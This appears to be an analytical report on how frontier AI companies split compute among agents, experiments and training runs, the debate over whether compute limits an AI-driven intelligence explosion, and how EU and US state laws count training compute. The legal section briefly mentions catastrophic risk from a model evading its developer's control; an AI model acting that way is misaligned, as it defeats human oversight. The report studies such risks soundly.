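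Two published bills give a rough idea of what 30,000 agents would cost. Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran up $1.3 million in a month with 100 agents, or about $13,000 each. Optimizing the work would have cut that to about $3,000 each, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. In an Anthropic demonstration, nine agents used about $18,000 of compute over 800 cumulative hours as they proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended AI safety problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

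| Basis for the cost | Per agent-hour | 30,000 agents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steinberger's agents, optimized | $4 | $1.1 billion |
| Steinberger's agents, full bill | $18 | $4.7 billion |
| Anthropic's safety research agents | $22.50 | $5.9 billion |

Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute at its third-quarter pace, according to Epoch AI, so these totals would be about 3% to 15% of its compute spending. The totals based on Steinberger's bill use API prices, and if the actual cost is 15 cents per dollar of API price, they fall to less than 2%. The $18,000 figure may be closer to actual cost, but it could also include chip time for the agents' experiments.

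Anthropic's safety figures also put an upper limit on the share of its research compute that AI-run research could have used. In the sample week, safety work took 6% of all research compute but 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Since 12% of half is 6%, AI-run research could have used at most about half of all research compute, and that much only if no other research went to safety. This limit holds only if both percentages cover the same pool of compute, and the true share could be far lower.

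### Agents against final training runs

Agent use alone probably cost OpenAI less than its final training runs as of August 2026. If final runs kept the 7% share of total compute that Epoch estimated for 2024, they would cost about $3.5 billion in 2026. Agent use would cost $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion a year on the illustration's assumptions, or about $1.6 billion with the log-normal average and the higher cost ratio. Agent use could have cost more than final runs only if those runs had become a much smaller share of the budget. The two would be about equal if final runs still cost $0.5 billion, as in 2024, but that seems unlikely because the budget has grown about sevenfold since then.

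The comparison is closer at Anthropic. If research takes two-thirds of its compute and final runs take 10% to 23% of research, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, final runs would cost $2.6 billion to $6 billion a year. Agent use would cost that much only if the highest unit cost reflects Anthropic's own spending, rather than a list price or the cost of experiments. The evidence leans against this, but Anthropic's count of agents is less conclusive than OpenAI's spending.

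The best measurements come from the Allen Institute, where the final runs for Olmo 3 took about 1.5 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning took 1.4 million. If rollouts took between a third and two-thirds of the reinforcement learning time, as in the example with two operations per parameter, they used 0.5 to 0.9 million chip-hours. Counting synthetic data lowered the final runs' share from about 18% to 16%, which implies roughly another million chip-hours. Rollouts and synthetic data together therefore used at least as much computing power as the final runs, and perhaps a third more, not counting evaluations or coding agents.

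OpenAI's leaked accounts also suggest that research uses a lot of inference, though they are less reliable evidence. The company's unconfirmed inference bill for 2024 exceeded its cost of revenue by $1.12 billion. Even if half of that excess paid for free users, about $0.56 billion of inference would still count as research spending, more than the $0.48 billion that Denain and Wu estimate for final runs. Coding agents can account for little of this, since OpenAI's median researcher barely used them even at the start of 2026. Rollouts, synthetic data and evaluations more likely account for it.

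Inference used in research had therefore probably overtaken final training runs before coding agents became a large expense. Agents alone could overtake final training runs soon afterwards. If OpenAI's agent use had kept doubling every month after mid-August, it would have passed $3.5 billion a year at cost between mid-October and mid-December 2026, depending on the cost ratio.

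## Why experiments take so much compute, and what could change the split

Experiments take most research compute because most ideas fail, and the smallest tests don't always show which ones. GPT-4.5's final run probably cost about $390 million. A failed run of that size would waste as much money as a thousand trials at one-thousandth the size, which would cost about $390,000 each.

This makes large rehearsals worth paying for. Suppose a recipe has a 30% chance of failing at full size, and a rehearsal at a tenth of the size would catch two out of three failures. Without the rehearsal, the expected loss is $117 million, or 30% of the full run's $390 million cost. The rehearsal costs $39 million and cuts the expected loss to $39 million, so the company saves $39 million on average, not counting the months it would have lost on its best cluster.

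Testing ideas in stages reduces the number of large trials, but those trials still use most of the compute. In the invented example below, a company starts with 800 ideas, and a quarter of the ideas tested at each stage pass.

| Stage | Runs | Size of each run | Total compute, in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 800 | 1/1,000 | 0.8 |
| Medium trials | 200 | 1/100 | 2 |
| Large trials | 50 | 1/10 | 5 |
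| Final run | 1 | Full size | 1 |

The final run takes 11% of the compute. Each stage uses two and a half times as much compute as the one before, because its runs are ten times larger and there are a quarter as many. If one idea in ten passed each stage, the final run's share would be 29%. If medium trials were enough to pick the best ideas, it would be 26%. The split therefore depends heavily on how well small runs predict the results of large ones.

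Some evidence suggests that small experiments predict large-scale results imperfectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better pre-training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some of the gains at large scale would thus have been weaker or absent in small trials. Another possible explanation for the gap is that developers kept building larger models and so looked for algorithms that suited them.

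Nobody outside the companies knows how large their experiments are. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI probably spent on experiments in 2024 would have paid for about 11 runs the size of GPT-4.5's, more than 1,100 runs a hundredth of that size, or any mixture in between. The Allen Institute for AI published its totals, which show that its average development run used about 0.5% as much electricity as the average final run of a released OLMo model. But those 813 development runs could include a few very large ones, and the institute's models are far smaller than those of the frontier companies.

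### How long a final run can usefully last

A company could give its final run more compute by training for longer. But algorithms and chips improve in the meantime, so a run that starts later can do more each day. Epoch AI calculates that, for this reason, runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

A simple version of the argument gives the same answer. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and cannot change its algorithms or chips once the run begins. Delaying the start by one day loses one day of training, which is a fraction 1/L of a run that lasts L days. The delay also makes the remaining days more productive by a fraction g, the daily rate of improvement. The gain and the loss balance when

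L = 1 ÷ g

Epoch assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that chips each year deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar as the year before. Together these give a continuous rate of improvement of ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year, so L is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Faster progress lowers the limit. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch that progress across the whole process of building a model, including post-training, is tenfold a year. At that rate, the formula gives a limit of only 4.6 months, slightly longer than the four months that GPT-4.5 probably took.

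Using 38 models with known training times, Epoch found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips per run to keep training compute growing at the same rate, either in larger clusters or spread over several sites. The limit is less strict if a developer can add new chips during a run, which Epoch thinks is possible with some engineering work.

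The time limit does not explain why final runs take so little of a company's compute. GPT-4.5 used about 7% of OpenAI's chip time in 2024. Extending the run to 8.6 months would have raised that to only 16%, because the run occupied less than a quarter of the company's chips. OpenAI used the rest for other work, and some of those chips were in other data centers without fast enough links to join the run.

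### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI expanded its research compute while shrinking its most important final run, the one for its 2025 flagship, GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that the run shrank because post-training had become a better use of compute. With the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and still match the old performance. In Epoch's illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

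OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Each reinforcement learning trial runs its rollouts on the model being tested, so a trial takes more compute with a larger model. OpenAI also needed to collect good training tasks, and it was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been doing better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model on a larger one's output.

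On this account, a shortage of compute for experiments helped keep the final run small. People usually assume the reverse, that experiments get whatever compute the final run leaves over.

Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the industry's largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those very large runs produced models that did no better than smaller ones, and Epoch gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example.

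Epoch expected this to change with GPT-6. By one estimate, developers could increase compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to the run's total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it.

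OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is little data to check the prediction against. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still called compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. In earlier data, the largest language-model runs were growing four- to fivefold a year and OpenAI's fleet about fourfold. If both trends had continued, final runs would have kept roughly the same share of OpenAI's compute.

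### Does research need more experiments when AI does the work?

Coding agents are giving the companies a large new supply of research labor. This labor could speed up progress a great deal without more chips if ideas and careful planning can replace experiments. But if every idea still needs a test on scarce hardware, the extra agents would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input, here labor, can replace another, here compute.

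The standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, is

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, L is labor from people and AI together, and α is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and if compute stays fixed, adding labor can raise the pace of progress only up to a limit.

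Suppose compute (K), labor (L) and research speed (Y) all equal 1 today, and α is 0.5. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times as much labor with the same compute would make research 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even infinite labor would only remove the 0.05, making research twice as fast. If σ = 0.95, ten times as much labor would make research 3.1 times as fast, and the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters.

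| Elasticity σ | Speed with 2 times the labor | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 23 | About 520,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

Doubling the labor gives nearly the same result for every elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58, so we can learn very little from small changes in staffing about what a thousandfold increase would do.

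The equal weights in the example probably overstate labor's contribution. If a company chooses its inputs to keep costs down, each input's weight should match its share of spending. Investor documents put OpenAI's 2024 staff costs at $700 million. Adding $4.5 billion for experiments makes labor 13% of the total. The share rises to 38% if everything except compute in the audited research accounts counts as labor. At σ = 1, these shares imply that ten times the labor would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, compared with 3.2 in the table.

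#### What Whitfill and Wu measured

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. Whitfill and Wu asked how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee:

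ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was σ = 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate, compute and labor are strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which extra labor alone adds nothing.

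The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating rate on fixed hardware. With σ above 1, an explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough. With σ below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

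The data are weak, with only 27 observations and no figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio they took from a report by The Information on OpenAI's 2024 spending. Estimates that Wu later produced with Denain put experiments at more than nine times final training at OpenAI in the same year. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if it were the same factor throughout, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data.

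The result for raw compute is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so under that method compute would eventually limit research even without the adjustment for near-frontier experiments.

#### Davidson's case that the limit is weak

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues against borrowing σ from other industries. An earlier Epoch article had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would cap AI software progress at about six times today's speed, and that estimates from across the economy imply caps of 2 to 100 times. He finds a cap below 10 times implausible because a vast number of very able researchers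 could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every piece of software, options that have no close equivalent in a factory.

He also points out that economists measured these elasticities where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while the argument about AI requires extrapolating over many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganize to use the input they have most of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize in days or weeks. The studies also looked at adding workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster too.

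Davidson's most direct reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the number of experiments grows even if compute does not. A critic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and those runs keep growing too. Davidson responds that over the past ten years the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

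This is good evidence against σ = 0, since progress should then have slowed however many researchers the companies had. It is weaker evidence against values such as 0.7, because the companies hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden a partial shortage of compute. The world's total is also a rough measure of what the leading companies could run. In 2025 OpenAI's fleet grew faster than the world's and the final training run for its flagship model shrank, so OpenAI could run more near-frontier experiments than before.

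Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. A shortage of compute would then have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay by Epoch's Anson Ho and Whitfill, is less favorable to an explosion. A summary posted with it says that giving compute a weight of about two-thirds, with σ = 1, cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below the level needed for acceleration.

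Later work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must grow that fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model and warns that this compute could be a bottleneck.

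#### The 2026 calculation by Cunningham and colleagues

Whitfill and Wu are among the nine people who wrote the September 2026 paper with Cunningham. They now call the 2025 findings on substitution inconclusive and take another route. They combine human labor, AI labor and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and ask how much it rises when models improve. Progress can accelerate without more people or chips if

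return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The remaining term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

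The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues have suggests that each point models gain raises staff productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing, so the gain was about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

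Their other method connects the threshold to the split of compute. If AI labor consists of many copies of a model, the gain in research effort per point is γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. They use values of γ between 0.15 and 0.3, from a 2023 study. Reaching the threshold of 0.15 would require agents to take about half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and even 100% would barely be enough if γ is 0.15. Agents probably took only a few percent of research compute at OpenAI in August 2026, so either the staff's reports of their own productivity are far too optimistic or the 2023 values of γ are too low for current models.

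If research strongly needs experiments, the gain per point here would shrink as agents multiply. To measure this need, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute, or asking managers what they could do with twice as much of each. The survey would be cheaper, but based on the table above, the answers for twice the labor would differ by only about a tenth between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58.

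The split will also provide some evidence about σ. As AI labor gets cheaper, a company that minimizes its costs will spend relatively more on experiments if σ is below 1 and relatively more on AI labor if σ is above 1. If the price of a given amount of research labor falls tenfold while the price of compute stays the same, the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on labor doubles with σ = 0.7 and falls to about a fortieth with σ = 2.58.

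### Forecasts of the split

The most detailed public forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), adopts the strong-complements view. It estimates how a leading AI company would use its compute through 2027, as background for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Dean calls the breakdown a best guess, not an informed forecast.

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
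| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| *Research in total (first four rows)* | *65%* | *68%* | *70%* | *83%* |
| *Estimates from company finances* | *OpenAI, 57–74%* | *OpenAI, 50–73%* | *Anthropic, first half, at least 66%* | |

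Estimates of total research compute have held up well so far, but estimates of how it is divided have not. Dean estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 25% for other research, while Epoch estimates 7% and 64%. Definitions account for some of the gap, because Dean's training runs may include large runs that produced no released model. The 2024 runs he describes also add up to less than 40%. He mentions 100,000 H100s working for four months on pre-training and two and a half months on reinforcement learning, which is about 22% of the year's chip time for an average fleet of 250,000.

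Dean expected agents to take up compute sooner than they did, and his figure for 2025 is 3% of all compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less, and probably far less. If agent use kept doubling every month after mid-August, it would have passed Dean's figure of 4% for 2026 between late September and late November.

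In the scenario, compute for experiments grows from about 10,000 H100s in 2024 to more than five million H100-equivalents in late 2027, while agents' share stays at 6%. Dean keeps it there because more agents would supply plenty of research labor but leave too little compute for their experiments. If Davidson is right that good ideas and small trials can replace much of that compute, we should expect more compute for agents and less for experiments. The shift toward experiments also depends on AI becoming a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman researcher later that year. Otherwise, Dean's numbers give little reason to expect experiments to rise much above 6%.

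Customer demand could shift the split toward inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference, so a company gives up more when it keeps chips for research. In Dean's forecast, however, serving falls to 13% of compute by late 2027, partly because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research.

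Companies have so far softened this conflict by getting more chips every year. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centers every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Without that speedup, companies will increasingly have to take the chips for additional experiments from customers or final runs.

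## What training-compute thresholds in law count and miss

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a model's training compute to decide which AI developers have extra safety duties. All four measure one model at a time, while most research compute goes to experiments spread over many models. Most of a company's research compute can therefore go uncounted even when its largest model is well over the threshold.

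A training-compute threshold triggers duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents, whereas a compute cap would forbid a developer to use more than a certain amount. None of the four laws contains a cap, so a company that meets its duties may train a model of any size. The table shows each law's status in December 2026.

| Law | Threshold | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
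| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model, report incidents. Large developers also publish a safety framework and report on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
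| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

California's start date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date for the audits and the safety framework. A federal executive order created a voluntary regime for frontier models, but it gives no compute figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National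 Security Agency (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

### What the European Union counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts toward that total. They do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of these rules on the guidelines.

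Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Reinforcement learning rollouts should also count, although the Commission does not name them. Discarded synthetic data counts too, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

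Developers may leave out several other kinds of compute:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improves the model only through lessons that humans learn from it, such as exploratory projects and failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a parent model from which the new model learned, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
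- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

Trial runs fall under the second item, so most experiment compute doesn't count. But the item is worded for research done by people. If coding agents run the experiments and change the training recipe themselves, the compute no longer improves the model only through what humans learn, so it could count under the general rule. The Commission notes that its list may change as technology evolves.

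The rule on synthetic data could matter a great deal for small models. The Commission approximates the compute needed to train a large language model as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Generation takes about two operations per parameter and token, as with rollouts. Suppose a model with P parameters trains on text from a teacher model with T parameters, and the company keeps a fraction k of that text. Then

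compute to generate the text ÷ compute to train on it = (2 × T ÷ k) ÷ (6 × P) = T ÷ (3 × k × P)

If a teacher model is ten times larger than the student and half of its text is kept, generating the text takes 6.7 times as much compute as training the student on the kept half. Epoch's midpoint estimate for training GPT-4o mini is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With these hypothetical proportions, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP if a little more than a third of its training text came from such a teacher. The rule is hard to apply because a company may use parts of one synthetic dataset in several models and drop the rest.

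The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. It treats a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which leaves out compute used to generate synthetic data.

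Developers have to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If they expect to pass 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission treats the start of that run as the beginning of the model's lifecycle, during which the developer has to keep assessing and reducing the model's risks. Smaller experimental runs happen before the lifecycle begins, so this duty does not cover them.

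The Act's duties probably don't cover a model that a company never releases, either. They apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of such a model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it private and release smaller models trained on its output. The compute counted for each smaller model would include generating that output, but not training the large model.

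The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million.

### What the three American states count

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly the same words, as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definitions appear in AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

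None of the three definitions mentions trial runs, evaluations or synthetic data. A regulator could argue that the word "include" allows unlisted activities to count, but a developer would have little reason to read it that way. Because reinforcement learning counts, its rollouts probably do too.

The states' definition of a frontier model includes any model above 10^26 FLOP, even if the company never releases it, so in this respect the states cover more than the EU does. The definition also seems to include discarded versions. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, tries 20 post-training recipes on it and releases one of the resulting versions. All 20 meet the definition because the base model's compute counts toward each. The definition would therefore cover post-training experiments on a company's largest models but not on its smaller ones.

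Under California and New York law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. If it abandons its first such run halfway, it is still a frontier developer, although the unfinished model is not a frontier model.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. They must publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased models and the decision to use a model extensively inside the company.

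Internal inference doesn't count toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but the states regulate it separately. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. The three laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of event, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

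New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. In New York, the statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the company pays a share of the regulator's costs. The requirement is more like registration than a cap, since the amount of compute doesn't matter once the company has filed and paid.

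The table compares the counting rules. The entries for the states are readings of the statutes, which regulators and courts have yet to test.

| Use of compute | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the model | Counts | Counts |
| Trial runs of other models | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Discarded versions of the same base model | Usually doesn't count | Each version may be a frontier model itself |
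| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| A full-size model that the company never releases | Probably no duties | A frontier model if above 10^26 FLOP |
| Staff use of models, including coding agents | Not mentioned | Doesn't count, but large developers have separate duties |

### OpenAI's 2024 experiments against the 10^26 line

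OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how much research compute such a threshold can miss, although none of these duties applied that year. At $2 per H100-hour, the estimated $4.5 billion that went to experiments buys 2.25 billion chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would perform

2.25 × 10^9 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP

The total depends on utilization. At 10%, the experiments together used about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 30% about 2.4 × 10^27, which is 8 to 24 times the state threshold and 80 to 240 times the EU's. If the price was anywhere between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour, the range widens to 5 to 32 times the state threshold. The total would be below 10^26 only if utilization averaged less than about 1.25%, which seems implausibly low even for experiments.

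Each experiment could still have been far below the threshold. The earlier invented example of testing ideas in stages had 1,050 trial runs, the largest of which were a tenth the size of the final run. If the final run was GPT-4.5's, at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the trials would total 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which is within the estimated range for OpenAI. All of them would be below 10^26 FLOP. Fifty would be above 10^25, but the EU wouldn't count them because they were research.

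Full-size unreleased models would be the exception. If OpenAI spent a quarter of the $4.5 billion on unreleased models as expensive as GPT-4.5, it trained about three of them, and each would be a frontier model under the state laws. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it spent the money this way.

Most of OpenAI's released models from that period would also be below 10^26 FLOP. The table uses Epoch's estimates.

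| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Reasoning models built on GPT-4o | 1% to 30% more than GPT-4o | Probably | No |
| Sora Turbo | 1 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^26 | Unclear | Probably not |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 × 10^24 to 1 × 10^25 | Probably not, unless synthetic data adds much | No |

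Even GPT-4.5 may or may not have crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. At 15% utilization, the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu use for pre-training, its run would have taken just under 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI trained it on only 29,000 chips, the total would be about 9 × 10^25 even at 30% utilization. OpenAI knows the true number, so the uncertainty is more of a problem for outsiders checking compliance than for OpenAI itself.

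If GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's only model over 10^26 FLOP, its final training run used 8% to 19% of the company's research compute that year. A threshold at that level would have triggered duties for that model without counting most of the research that led to it.

The gap will narrow if training runs keep growing, because the threshold is fixed. Once a company's final run uses 10^27 FLOP, a rehearsal slightly more than a tenth of that size will exceed 10^26 FLOP and produce a model that counts as a frontier model. According to Crowell & Moring, a handful of models exceeded the threshold in 2026, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million, less than 0.4% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

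### The case for measuring single runs

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends these thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Supporters never meant them to measure a company's research. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. A developer can measure it early, before the model's abilities are known, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Those are considerable advantages over benchmark scores, which exist only after training. The paper also warns that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

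On this view, it is mostly good that the thresholds miss experiments. A small trial model is usually much less capable than the finished one, and nobody outside the company can use it. A rule requiring paperwork for each of the Allen Institute's 813 development runs would have given a regulator very little information about danger. Under the same rule, the invented company above would have had to file 1,050 reports to release one model.

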